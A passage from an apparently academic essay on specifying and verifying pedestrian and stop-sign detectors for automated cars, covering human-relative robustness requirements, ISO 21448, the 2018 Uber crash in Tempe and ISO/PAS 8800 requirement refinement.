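The ImageNet result is weaker evidence than it sounds. With Gaussian noise, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 99.53% to 99.08%, a drop of 0.45 points with a standard deviation of 0.61. A model passes only if the drop plus 1.645 standard deviations is at most zero. ResNet50 would therefore have needed to be about one point more accurate on noisy pictures than on clean ones, but its accuracy on clean pictures was already within 0.47 points of 100%. A model equally accurate on both would meet the written requirement but usually fail the test. Allowing a small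 drop and testing larger batches of pictures would give good models a realistic chance of passing.

ResNet50 classified a badly blurred car as a salamander, but this failure falls just outside the requirement because the visual change was 0.985 and human accuracy drops at 0.98.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, removed the weakness of comparing a model only with itself. They had 7,718 people sort pictures into 16 classes, again after 200 milliseconds, and plotted accuracy against visual change for 14 kinds of change. Their main score is

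HMRI = 1 − A(h > m) / A(h)

where A(h) is the area under the human curve and A(h > m) is the part of that area above the model's curve. A score of 1 means that the model at least matches people at every strength.

None of the 21 models matched people's accuracy over the whole range, and blur caused the largest gaps. With Gaussian noise, the best three outperformed people once the visual change exceeded 0.85. Retraining one model on altered pictures raised its score on glass blur from 0.57 to 0.77. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the gap may well be smaller now.

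The method also works for detectors. *DecompoVision* (Hu, Marsso et al., 2023) tests separately whether a model locates an object and whether it then classifies the object correctly. Two models both scored 0.39 overall for detecting people. On a scale from 0 to 1, one scored 0.77 on the location requirement and 0.84 on the classification requirement, while the other scored 0.81 and 0.73. Testing the two separately helps with borderline figures, because people who disagree about the class name may still agree that there is something to put a box around.

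### Berry's specification for an AI

Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the same difficulty but uses error rates instead of image changes. The task he considers is finding photographs that contain stop signs. He argues that without a complete specification of the task, we accept what people do in practice as correct. The specification then consists of measures of performance, acceptable values for those measures, and the facts about the system's use that justify the values.

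Experts classify a set of images by hand to produce what Berry calls a gold set. The team calculates each expert's recall and precision against the gold set and takes the averages, which he calls humanly achievable recall and humanly achievable precision. One natural requirement is that the system match or beat both averages.

The context matters because the same scores can be good enough for one use and not for another. Berry imagines one system that collects photographs of stop signs for training, and a second that looks for stop signs from a self-driving car. Suppose 200 of 1,000 photographs contain a stop sign, and the first system returns 400 photographs, of which 190 contain one. Its recall is 190 / 200 = 95%, and its precision is 190 / 400 = 47.5%. People can take their time checking the 400 photographs and discarding the wrong ones, which is less work than searching all 1,000. If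 people searching by hand would find no more than 95% of the photographs with stop signs, the system is acceptable. In the car, nobody has time to check, and falsely detecting a stop sign could make the car brake suddenly and cause a rear-end collision.

Berry expresses the relation between these parts with a formula from Zave and Jackson:

D, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, which here is to return only images that contain stop signs, and to do this as well as a human would. S is the specification, with its measures and acceptable values. D contains the assumptions about the world, including that the training data are true and representative. The formula means that D and S together must be enough to guarantee R. Because D and R are about real roads, only evidence can show that the formula holds.

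When a task has no mathematical definition, Berry decides whether an implementation satisfies its specification by comparing it with human performance. The team measures how well people and the system do the task, then uses the context to judge what the difference means. Berry doesn't expect a plain yes or no. If the system's recall beats the human average but its precision just misses it, engineers have to decide whether that is good enough. He compares such a specification to "fast response time", which the handbook he co-wrote uses as an example of vagueness.

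A contract could replace some of this judgement with numbers, but the companies would have to agree on whose performance to use. In the lecture slides *RE for AI*, Berry (2021) adds that the minimum, maximum or median may sometimes be a better choice than the average. Suppose five experts have recalls of 99.9%, 99.8%, 99.7%, 99.6% and 96%, the last because that expert was tired. The average is 99% and the median is 99.7%, so a contract that used the average would let the detector miss more than three times as many signs as one that used the median.

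The human figures also need to be measured. For stop signs, Berry guesses a recall of about 99% in the article and 99.99% in the slides. Over 10,000 stop signs, the first figure means 100 misses and the second means one.

### A repeatable test with the same undecided cases

Both proposals make requirements easier to verify. Two laboratories using the same pictures, thresholds and software should get nearly the same result. The thresholds also seem fairly stable, since *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* reports similar curves from random subsets containing 60% of the images. But the thresholds don't carry over to other kinds of picture. People's accuracy with frost drops at 0.84 on ImageNet but at 0.61 on CIFAR-10. A carmaker would need new answers from people for its own camera and for pedestrians, though 5,000 glimpses of 0.2 seconds take only about 17 minutes to view for each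 kind of change.

Neither proposal specifies whether a scooter rider is a pedestrian. The formula for correctness-preservation takes the right answers as given, in f\*. In the ImageNet experiment, they came from ImageNet's class hierarchy, and the participants had no say in its category boundaries. For example, ResNet50 labelled one photograph of a car "grille", which is "not car" in the hierarchy.

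The experiments vary image quality, but figures usually become borderline because of what is happening in the street. The man in the taxi gradually becomes a pedestrian as he stands up, and adding blur or frost to an image doesn't reproduce that change. Hu and colleagues exclude changes that can't be expressed as image operations, such as changing a pedestrian's clothes. Their method is useful for determining how much snow an invariant should cover, but it can't determine what the detector should have answered before snow was added.

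Asking people doesn't determine the correct answer when they disagree about the clear picture. If 60% would call the man a pedestrian and 40% wouldn't, two people chosen at random agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. Forcing people to choose between two answers also hides the doubt of anyone who would rather say "can't tell".

In Berry's scheme, such disagreement can lower the standard for detecting clear pedestrians. Suppose a gold set contains 98,000 clear pedestrians and 2,000 borderline figures that three of five experts called pedestrians. The average expert misses 0.4% of the clear pedestrians, or 392, and votes against the majority on 40% of the borderline figures, or 800. That makes 1,192 misses in 100,000, so the humanly achievable recall is about 98.8%. A detector that agreed with the majority on every borderline figure could miss 1,192 clear pedestrians, three times as many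 as the average expert, and still match the experts' recall. The team can prevent this by calculating human and machine recall for clear figures separately from borderline ones.

Berry also mentions agreement between the system and people as an alternative measure, which handles disagreement better. If a figure divides people evenly, either answer agrees with half of them, which is as often as they agree with each other. If everyone calls the figure a pedestrian, only that answer agrees with them. The measure would therefore allow either answer in evenly divided cases but only the shared answer in clear ones, provided the team applies it to each figure instead of averaging over all of them.

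But some cases need a decision whether or not people agree about them. Berry criticises an example from Rahimi, Guo and colleagues, a requirement to detect pedestrians "on foot, on a scooter and on a wheelchair", because he can't see how it is easier to act on than other high-level requirements. He is right that it doesn't help a programmer find a scooter in an image. But annotators can learn from it that scooter riders count, which they couldn't learn from "as well as a human would".

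### Whether human performance is the right safety target

Berry argues that a system that matches human recall and precision will have no more accidents than a person doing the same task, and that society can accept this. In the slides, he adds that the question is for society and ethicists to settle and write into liability law.

The claim about accidents doesn't follow from the scores, because recall counts a person in the lane and a person behind a fence equally. People also look again, so a driver who overlooks a pedestrian at first glance may notice her half a second later, while a detector that fails to recognize people in long raincoats may miss the same person in every image.

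An alternative is to start from the failures the public can tolerate. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues for comparing image classifiers with real-world safety targets, and reproduces the limits that an international standard sets for safety equipment. For rarely used equipment, the limit is one failure in 100 uses at the second-lowest of four safety levels and one in 10,000 at the highest. Berry's two guesses about human recall match these limits exactly. The comparison is rough because a car's detector runs continuously, but it suggests that "as good as a human" could mean a fairly modest target or a very demanding one.

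Safety can also require less than human performance on each image, because a system can combine results from several images. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) derives the permitted miss rate of a sign detector from the safety of the whole system. The system's software confirms a sign after at least six detections in a series of images and rejects it after at least seven non-detections, which would fit a series of 12. The paper's candidate range for the miss rate on a single image is about 9% to 18%. A person who overlooked 18% of signs would be a poor driver, but if misses were independent, a detector with that miss rate would miss seven or more images out of 12 only about 0.2% of the time.

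Missed detections are seldom independent, though. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching another that has stopped. The tracking software loses the stopped car after nine misses in a row, and five more lead to a crash. Fog or a dirty lens could affect all 14 images, so such changes are worth testing. But Hu and colleagues choose the images and the strength of the changes at random, and don't measure how long a run of misses lasts.

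The human standard also sets no requirements once fog is thick enough to affect people's answers, which is when a driver most needs help. The models that outperformed people in heavy noise suggest that a detector can sometimes do better than people. A team that wants this has to take the limit on conditions from the operational design domain instead, and require the car to slow down or stop when that limit is exceeded.

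### Glimpses of still pictures

The participants looked at single photographs for a fifth of a second. A driver at 100 km/h takes about 2.9 seconds to cover 80 metres, so she can look at a person that far ahead for 14 times as long. She also sees the person move and knows whether there is a bus stop or a school nearby. This context can help her classify a figure that would be doubtful in a still picture, such as a motionless shape in a shop window, so the thresholds probably underestimate what an attentive driver can tolerate.

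The researchers chose a short exposure to make the comparison between people and machines fair, since people given longer can reconsider. They also present their requirements as a minimum. If a person can recognise a car in a glimpse, without context, it seems reasonable to expect the same of a driving system. On this view, the missing context makes the requirement too lenient, but a model that fails it still has a problem. This argument is weaker for pedestrians, because no participant in the 2022 study had to identify one.

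The image changes also may not match the ones a car will meet. The 2022 tests gave every strength setting the same weight, and the researchers acknowledge that heavy snow matters less in the tropics. Shahbeigi and Proma (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, propose that experts on cameras, safety and the application choose the disturbances together, using the operational design domain to decide which ones matter. They describe their position paper as an initial step. A carmaker could combine the two approaches by letting the experts choose the disturbances and then measuring how much of each one people tolerate, ideally using video of the roads where the car will drive.

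## How ISO 21448 treats incomplete specifications

A detector that performs as well as people still has gaps in its specification, and the carmaker has to decide whether the car is safe enough to sell despite them. ISO 21448 addresses that decision by treating a deficient specification as a source of hazard. Under the standard, engineers should look for such deficiencies and make them less dangerous, but they don't have to fill every gap before release.

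According to the introduction to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the older standard, ISO 26262, assumes that the intended functionality is safe. ISO 21448 drops this assumption. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means the absence of unreasonable risk from deficiencies in what engineers specified or in what the technology can do.

The standard applies to functions that depend on complex sensors and algorithms to understand a situation. It excludes older functions, such as airbags, that have well-trusted methods of design and testing, so it does not cover the pothole case that Spanfelner and colleagues used in 2012.

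### What counts as an insufficiency

ISO 21448 covers insufficiencies of specification at the level of the whole vehicle. It also covers insufficiencies of specification and performance in the system's electrical and electronic elements, such as the detector.

In ISO 21448, an **insufficiency of specification** is a "specification, possibly incomplete" that, when one or more triggering conditions activate it, contributes to hazardous behaviour or to an inability to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, "reasonably foreseeable indirect misuse". A driver falling asleep while he is supposed to be supervising the car is an example of such misuse. In one of ISO's examples of an insufficiency of specification, the system can't handle an uncommon road sign because the sign isn't part of the specification.

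A **performance insufficiency** is a "limitation of the technical capability" that contributes to the same outcomes when a triggering condition activates it. Examples are a sensor whose range is too short and a computer that is too slow.

A **triggering condition** is a "specific condition of a scenario" that initiates a system reaction contributing to either outcome. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that brakes because it mistakes a highway road sign for a vehicle in front. The triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake, and the system's tendency to make that mistake is a performance insufficiency.

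Under these definitions, an incomplete specification isn't necessarily insufficient. If the specification leaves open whether a woman pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist, but the car brakes in the same way for both, the gap doesn't contribute to anything hazardous and the standard permits it. A complete specification can also be insufficient, for example if it fixes a following distance that is too short.

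Shortly before publication, ISO changed its definition of an insufficiency of specification. The draft of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2021) described it as "leading to hazardous behaviour", while the published text uses "contributing to". The new wording fits gaps that are harmless on their own but dangerous in combination with a weakness elsewhere. ISO calls these multiple-point functional insufficiencies.

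A note adds that "specification" includes requirements that engineers derive from other documents or from safety analyses, even if their company doesn't call them a specification. The 80-metre requirement for the detector is therefore part of the specification, and a rule on who counts as a pedestrian would be too.

### From specification to operation

The clauses of ISO 21448 cover, in order, the stages from a car's first specification to its use on the road. Suppose a team starts with the running example and hasn't decided whether scooter riders count as pedestrians.

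1. **Specification and design (clause 5).** The team describes the function, the conditions it is for and the elements that will perform it. It writes that the system shall detect pedestrians within 80 metres.
2. **Hazard identification (clause 6).** The team works out which behaviour of the vehicle could hurt somebody, such as failing to brake for a person. It evaluates the risk and sets criteria for how much risk may remain.
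3. **Search for insufficiencies and triggering conditions (clause 7).** The team looks for weaknesses that could cause this behaviour and for conditions that would activate them. It may notice here that the annotators have been leaving out scooter riders, and that one crossing at dusk would set off the hazard. It then judges whether the system's response is acceptable.
4. **Functional modification (clause 8).** If the response isn't acceptable, the team can change the system, restrict the function, hand control to the driver or take measures against misuse.
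5. **Verification against known scenarios (clauses 9 and 10).** The team plans its tests, then checks the sensors, the planning software, the brakes and steering, and the whole system in the scenarios it has identified.
6. **Validation against unknown scenarios (clause 11).** The team estimates the risk from scenarios it hasn't identified, for example by driving long distances on ordinary roads.
7. **Release (clause 12).** The team evaluates the evidence and recommends for or against release.
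8. **Operation (clause 13).** The company watches for problems in cars that customers are using, and resolves them. ISO added this clause in the 2022 edition.

Clause 8 deals with changing the specification. ISO defines a functional modification as an "alteration of a functional specification", and clause 8.4 covers updating the input to "Specification and design". The team in the example would add scooter riders to the requirement, have the images relabelled, and repeat the later steps. The team may also have to return to clause 8 after a failure in testing or on the road.

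Under Clause 7, engineers search for gaps that nobody has marked. The clause therefore suits category words better than the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 rule against items "to be defined", which covers only marked gaps.

### The four scenario areas

ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas, depending on whether the team knows about a scenario and whether the car behaves hazardously in it.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
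|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: an adult walks over a crossing in daylight and the car stops | Area 2: the team has found that the car doesn't brake for scooter riders at dusk |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: nobody thought of a man carrying a ladder, but the car stops for him | Area 3: nobody thought of a man on powered shoes, and the car doesn't stop for him |

The process is meant to shrink areas 2 and 3. When a tester finds the man on powered shoes, the scenario moves from area 3 to area 2, and once the team has corrected the car's behaviour, the scenario moves to area 1. A team can list the contents of area 2 but can only estimate how much risk is left in area 3. Nobody can show that area 3 is empty, partly because of Waismann's open texture: new kinds of road user can appear after the car goes on sale.

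Sorting scenarios by what the car does makes the category word less important. An observer can tell that the car nearly hit a man on powered shoes without deciding whether he is a pedestrian.

### How a car can pass with gaps in its specification

An acceptance criterion represents "the absence of an unreasonable level of risk". It can be a number that a company derives from traffic statistics, such as one accident per so many kilometres. It can also be a comparison, so that an unwanted steering correction might be acceptable if it disturbs the car no more than a gust of side wind. A validation target is a value that helps to show that the car meets the criterion, such as a certain number of hours of driving without hazardous behaviour. ISO's examples use letters in place of numbers, so each company has to choose and defend its own numbers.

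Suppose the criterion allows one hazardous failure to brake per million kilometres. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate, a car that fails exactly that often has about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of driving 3 million kilometres without a failure. A failure-free drive of that length would therefore give the company 95% confidence that the car meets the criterion, so it is a reasonable validation target.

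Suppose the specification overlooks scooter riders, and this causes one failure per 10 million kilometres. The probability that the gap causes no failure during the test drive is e⁻⁰·³, or about 74%, so the car may well pass without anyone discovering the gap. If its other failures add up to less than 0.9 per million kilometres, the total is below one, and by this criterion the car passes correctly.

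The gap matters more after release. If 100,000 customers each drive 12,000 kilometres a year, they cover 1.2 billion kilometres, and the gap causes about 120 failures to brake. The company should notice the pattern and change the specification, but only after some scooter riders have been in danger.

An average over all kilometres can also hide a risk that falls on one group. In this example, the car might endanger scooter riders far more than other people even though the total risk is acceptable. ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", and a company could reasonably conclude that this calls for a separate limit for each group. It would then need category words again to define the groups.

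"Hazardous" is also a vague word. ISO 21448 suggests that physical parameters can define when a behaviour counts as hazardous. For example, a team might count passing within 1 metre of a person at more than 30 km/h as hazardous. Someone has to choose the numbers for this sharpening, as with the height of a drivable kerb.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into an automated test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The most detailed account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber could not have applied ISO 21448 to this car, because the first version was published in 2019 and covers vehicles in series production, but the standard's definitions are still useful for analysing what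 went wrong.

The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar first detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
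| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Changes several times between vehicle and other | Changes between not moving and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The class assigned to an object affected its predicted path. The system normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated the woman as a new object while she walked across the road.

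When the system detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had designed it this way because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. By the end of that second, braking at the system's limit of 7 m/s² could no longer prevent the collision, and the design didn't allow hard braking merely to soften an impact. The system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been streaming a video on her phone, took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

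### What the design left out

The NTSB says that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", meaning people who cross away from a crossing. However, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, the system could still predict a path from such pedestrians' speed if it consistently classified them as pedestrians, although it gave them no explicit goal. It never consistently classified the woman as a pedestrian, so it could not predict her path this way.

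In the standard's terms, this looks like a multiple-point insufficiency. The system might have predicted that she would cross if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, or if it had kept her earlier positions when her class changed. The triggering condition was a person crossing the road at night, away from a crosswalk, with a bicycle at her side.

For the operators, at least, the scenario belonged in area 2, which covers known hazardous scenarios. Uber's test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told the investigators that they encountered people crossing the road outside crosswalks, and Uber had trained them for such encounters. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from limitations it should have anticipated.

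Uber's safety record didn't reveal the problem either. It listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, and Uber's vehicle had struck something in only two of them, a bent bollard and a parked car. Uber would have met a validation target of "no pedestrians struck" until the night of the crash. When a human operator can take over, a company also has to count the times the car would have hit someone if the operator hadn't stepped in.

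Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite the crash as one of the most notable failures to result from poor safety requirements. The NTSB supports this only in part. It names the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. In ISO's terms, a supervising driver watching a video counts as indirect misuse, so the second half of ISO's definitions also applies to the crash. Uber later installed a camera that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds.

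### Specification or performance

Some of the failures in Tempe are easy to sort into ISO's two kinds, and others aren't.

| What the system did | Kind of insufficiency | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gave pedestrians away from crossings no goal of crossing | Specification | It followed a design that left out common behaviour |
| Treated "other" objects as stationary | Specification | It followed a rule that was wrong for a moving person |
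| Suppressed braking for one second | Specification | Uber chose this deliberately |
| Discarded earlier positions when the class changed | Probably specification | It was a design rule, but may have conflicted with a requirement to track objects |
| Classified the woman as a vehicle | Performance | She was not a vehicle in any sense the designers could have intended |
| Classified her as a bicycle | Unclear | It depends on what the class was supposed to cover |
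| Never classified her as a pedestrian | Unclear | The NTSB gives two explanations |

The NTSB explains the last failure in two different ways. In its account of the recorded data, it says the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, which the design hadn't considered. That would be an insufficiency of specification. In its analysis, it says the system could identify pedestrians but didn't assign them a goal of crossing there, and that identifying objects is difficult for any such system, which suggests an insufficiency of performance. Both may have contributed, but the report doesn't show how much each did.

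The label "bicycle" is even harder to judge, because the person was pushing a bicycle. If Uber's instructions to annotators put people pushing bicycles in the pedestrian class, the detector made a mistake. If they put them in the bicycle class, the detector was briefly right and the specification was at fault, because it led the system to predict that someone on foot would travel along the lane like a rider. If the instructions didn't cover such people, the label may not have been wrong, even though the prediction clearly was.

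The same difficulty arises with any vague category word. Suppose a detector misses a scooter rider and the car hits him. If "pedestrian" includes scooter riders, the requirement was adequate and the detector performed badly. If it doesn't, the detector met the requirement, but the requirement was inadequate. If nobody has decided whether it does, the carmaker can blame the supplier's detector while the supplier blames the carmaker's requirement, and ISO's definitions don't settle the dispute.

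Even when a requirement is worded precisely, what it covers can determine whether a failure counts as a performance insufficiency or an insufficiency of specification. According to a note in the standard, a developer may take the known limits of the technology into account when defining the intended behaviour. If a camera can't see people in heavy rain, it has a performance insufficiency under a requirement to detect people in all weather. If the requirement excludes heavy rain, the same limitation is part of the specification, which is insufficient if the car still drives in heavy rain.

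The distinction often matters little for safety, since the standard requires engineers to deal with both kinds, but it matters for choosing a remedy. Better training might have stopped the system from classifying the woman as a vehicle, but it wouldn't have made the system assign pedestrians a goal of crossing the road.

Most of Uber's changes after the crash were of the kinds that clause 8 lists. Uber modified the system so that it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing anywhere, and so that it kept an object's history when the object's class changed. Uber also stopped suppressing emergency braking, and restricted the function by testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h) on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. In Uber's simulation of the crash with later software, the system recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away and braked in time. The simulation included all the technical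 changes at once, so it doesn't show which of them would have saved her.

Uber had previously disabled Volvo's own emergency braking because the two systems' radars could interfere, but now it also left that braking switched on. Volvo's system could respond to both pedestrians and cyclists who moved into the car's path, so it mattered less whether someone was labelled a pedestrian or a cyclist.

### Missing cases and undecided ones

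ISO 21448 allows a company to release a car with a partial specification, provided the remaining risk is reasonable. Engineers must still search for gaps in the specification, reduce the risk from those they find, and estimate the risk from those they haven't found.

This works well for missing cases. Once somebody points out that pedestrians cross away from crossings, everyone can agree on what the specification should say, because nobody wants the car to hit them. But finding an undecided case, such as the scooter rider, doesn't settle what the specification should say about it.

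ISO 21448 defines 34 terms, including ones for a specification that leaves something out and an insufficiency that nobody knows about, but none for a case that nobody has decided. The nearest is "potential insufficiency of specification", which applies when engineers haven't yet established whether a gap can contribute to a hazard. That term doesn't fit the scooter riders, because the doubt there is about what a word means rather than what a gap could lead to.

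A note on "ground truth" treats uncertainty in perception as a lack of information. According to the note, only a simulation can contain a complete and objective scene, and what a car or driver perceives is an "incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain and potentially erroneous projection" of the truth. This is right about a person hidden behind a van, but it doesn't help classify the man halfway out of a taxi, who is in full view. The note doesn't address such borderline cases, though it is compatible with them because it doesn't claim that every object has a correct class.

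The process can still help a team with undecided cases, because it focuses on what the car does. The team could list scooter riders as a potential insufficiency and work out how the car would behave under each classification. If the car would brake safely either way, the team can leave the question open. If one classification leads the software to predict that a scooter will move at walking pace, the team has found a hazard and a reason to choose the other classification or stop basing the prediction on the class. In Tempe, this exercise would have shown that classifying a woman with a bicycle as a "bicycle" produced a dangerous prediction.

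However, the ISO 21448 process doesn't specify which figures a tester should count in the miss rate. A company that relies on the standard to justify leaving "pedestrian" vague may have a good argument about risk, but the detector's requirement is no easier to verify.

### The coming revision

A second edition is in preparation and will replace the 2022 one, according to *Véhicules routiers*, ISO's French-language page for the project. DIN's *Road vehicles*, the German standards institute's project page, gives 14 October 2025 as the start date. The project had reached the working draft stage by 3 July 2026, according to the entry for ISO's *Road vehicles* in a national catalogue of standards. The scope on ISO's French-language page is unchanged and still distinguishes insufficiencies of specification from insufficiencies of performance, though a working draft can change a good deal before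 publication.

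## How ISO/PAS 8800 treats incomplete specifications

A carmaker that follows ISO 21448 produces an argument about the risk of the whole car, but its supplier still needs a requirement for the detector. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers the step between the two. Its introduction states that AI has so many uses and changes so quickly that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" on the process or the product. The document instead offers principles that each project can use to make its own case that its AI is safe enough.

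### What the AI system receives and reports

According to *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), a system or component counts as an AI system under ISO/PAS 8800 if it uses at least one AI model. In the running example, the AI system is the detector and the ordinary code that prepares its images and filters its boxes.

Hazard analysis is outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800. Engineers do it for the whole vehicle under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, then allocate safety requirements to the AI system. According to slides from Jama Software (2025), which sells tools for managing requirements, the ISO 21448 process gives the AI team the required functionality, the allocated safety requirements and a description of the surroundings. In return, the AI team provides evidence that it has met the requirements, along with the insufficiencies and triggering conditions it has found. *AI Safety Assurance in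 Electric Vehicles* (2025), which applies ISO/PAS 8800 to software that estimates a battery's charge, also stresses that information has to flow in both directions repeatedly.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates that a tester can check. The paper says nobody has done this for level 3 systems, which drive themselves under some conditions but can ask the driver to take over. If that is right, a team can follow ISO/PAS 8800 carefully and still start from error rates that no one has justified.

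### How clause 9 refines a requirement

Clause 9 covers the derivation of AI safety requirements. The free preview shows only its headings, so readers without a copy of the standard depend on published applications. The most detailed is Hawkins (2025), *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, published by the British standards body BSI. It follows a road sign detector from the allocated requirements to the final tests. Its method is similar to that of the AMLAS guidance, which Hawkins also led the work on.

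The allocated requirements need refining because a developer can't train or test a network against them directly. In the use case, the vehicle-level analysis sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. The network processes individual images, so the team has to convert the per-mile limit into one that applies to images.

Refinement is also meant to manage uncertainty. Nobody can prove that a network's output is right for every image, so each refined requirement must trace either to something outside the AI system (an allocated requirement, an assumption or a critical scenario) or to a possible cause of the system's insufficiencies. A requirement might therefore set a permitted error rate or address a known weakness, such as poor performance in glare.

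Teams describe the input space, the range of inputs for which they specify the AI system, in two ways. The semantic description is an ODD, which covers the world in front of the camera. The syntactic description covers properties of the data, such as the size and resolution of the images. Hawkins expects teams to develop both gradually, as they learn which features of the surroundings affect the output. Ordinary code can also reject images that are too dark or noisy before they reach the network, as long as the car can respond safely when this happens.

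The remaining parts of the clause cover limiting inadequate outputs and choosing metrics and thresholds. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at Qualcomm, 2026) gives a worked example, in which an AI system checks whether a car is on a motorway where the driver may take her hands off the wheel. The danger is that the system mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway.

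They start from a requirement to use "diverse sensing procedures" to keep the car within its ODD. "Diverse" is vague, and the refined version replaces it with at least three sources: satellite positioning, a camera and radar. Other refined requirements set limits:

- The system must correctly classify the car as inside or outside the ODD at least 99% of the time in ordinary day and night driving, with at most one false classification in ten hours.
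- Accuracy must not differ by more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas.
- If the system's confidence that the car is inside the ODD falls below 0.80, it must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds.

The confidence limit handles uncertainty while the car is driving, and the team can also adjust it. If tests show more than, say, one undesired event per million kilometres, Abbaspour and colleagues suggest raising the limit to 0.85 and testing again.

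But refinement can introduce new defects. The system must compute its confidence at least five times a second. If it classifies the car's position equally often, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would permit 1,800 false classifications, but the same requirement permits only one. Perhaps a run of wrong answers counts as a single false classification, but the requirement doesn't include that rule. "Suburban" is also a category word, and someone has to define where the suburbs end before anyone can measure the 2%. Abbaspour and colleagues describe the example as a proof of concept and report no test results.

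### What "complete" means

Hawkins reports that one aim of this phase is to specify a "complete and consistent" set of AI safety requirements. Another is to specify the AI system's limitations over its input space, so the team responsible for the rest of the vehicle can deal with them. The AI team must report if the system doesn't fully conform to its requirements, or if it meets them in only part of the input space.

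These aims are compatible because the reports concern the detector's performance. A set of requirements can be complete even if no detector meets all of it.

But "complete" could mean either exhaustive, with the right output specified for every possible image, or sufficient, so that a system that meets the requirements is safe enough. The second meaning fits much better, because the aim continues with the words "sufficient to ensure AI safety". The team must also justify that its refined requirements are reasonable for achieving the allocated ones or for preventing or mitigating insufficiencies. Hawkins's list of aims and duties includes no requirement to specify an output for every input, which Salay and Czarnecki thought ISO 26262 required.

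On this reading, completeness depends on the rest of the car. Requirements that are complete for a car that brakes for every person may become incomplete, without being changed, when a software update makes the car predict people's movements from their class.

Learned components lack the detailed requirements a programmer would code from, but the use case still has requirements, which a tester needs to judge how many errors are too many. In *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, slides for a space-agency conference, Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) write that confidence in a learned model depends heavily on testing "in the absence of specified requirements". This is true only of the detailed requirements.

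### Three requirements for stop signs

The use case allocates three safety requirements to the learned component. The first, SR1, requires the component to correctly detect stop signs on the car's planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames in which one exists within 80 metres. The distance is based on the car's top speed and worst-case braking, and the 95% is based on how many detections the car's decision software needs before it can respond safely.

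At 50 km/h, a car takes about 5.8 seconds to cover 80 metres, and a camera recording 20 frames a second captures about 115 frames in that time. If the 95% applies to each sign, the detector may miss any one sign in at most five of those frames, which should leave plenty of chances to stop. If it applies to all frames combined, a detector could miss one sign in 20 completely and still pass. The vehicle-level limit is on missed signs, so Hawkins presumably intends something closer to the first reading, but the wording could mean either.

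The second requirement, SR2, limits false detections, because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. Where no stop sign exists on the planned path, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". It is unclear whether "with a probability > 99%" applies to detecting a stop sign or to not detecting one.

If it belongs to "shall not detect", the component must report nothing in more than 99% of such frames. An hour of driving at 20 frames a second produces 72,000 frames, so this allows fewer than 720 false detections an hour.

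If it modifies "detect", the requirement forbids only detecting a nonexistent sign with a probability above 99%. A detector that reported a nonexistent sign in 71,000 of the 72,000 frames would then comply. Any engineer who knows the requirement's purpose would reject this reading as absurd. But engineers also use "probability" for the score that a detector attaches to each box. With that meaning, the requirement would forbid only false detections with a score above 0.99, and a detector that reported a nonexistent sign in every frame with a score of 0.95 would comply. Someone who works with detectors could easily read the requirement this way.

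The criterion in ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 is meant to catch ordinary ambiguities like this one, and Hawkins could remove it by saying which meaning he had in mind. The sentence is also a negative statement, which is on the standard's list of wording to avoid. One clearer version is "In more than 99% of frames in which no stop sign stands on the planned path, the component shall report none." The category word doesn't cause the ambiguity, since the original sentence would be just as ambiguous about pedestrians.

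Even on the sensible reading, 720 false detections an hour is one every five seconds. Whether this is safe depends on the decision software, which might ignore a sign that appears in only one frame. It would have more trouble with an advertising board that the detector mistakes for a stop sign in every frame until the car passes it.

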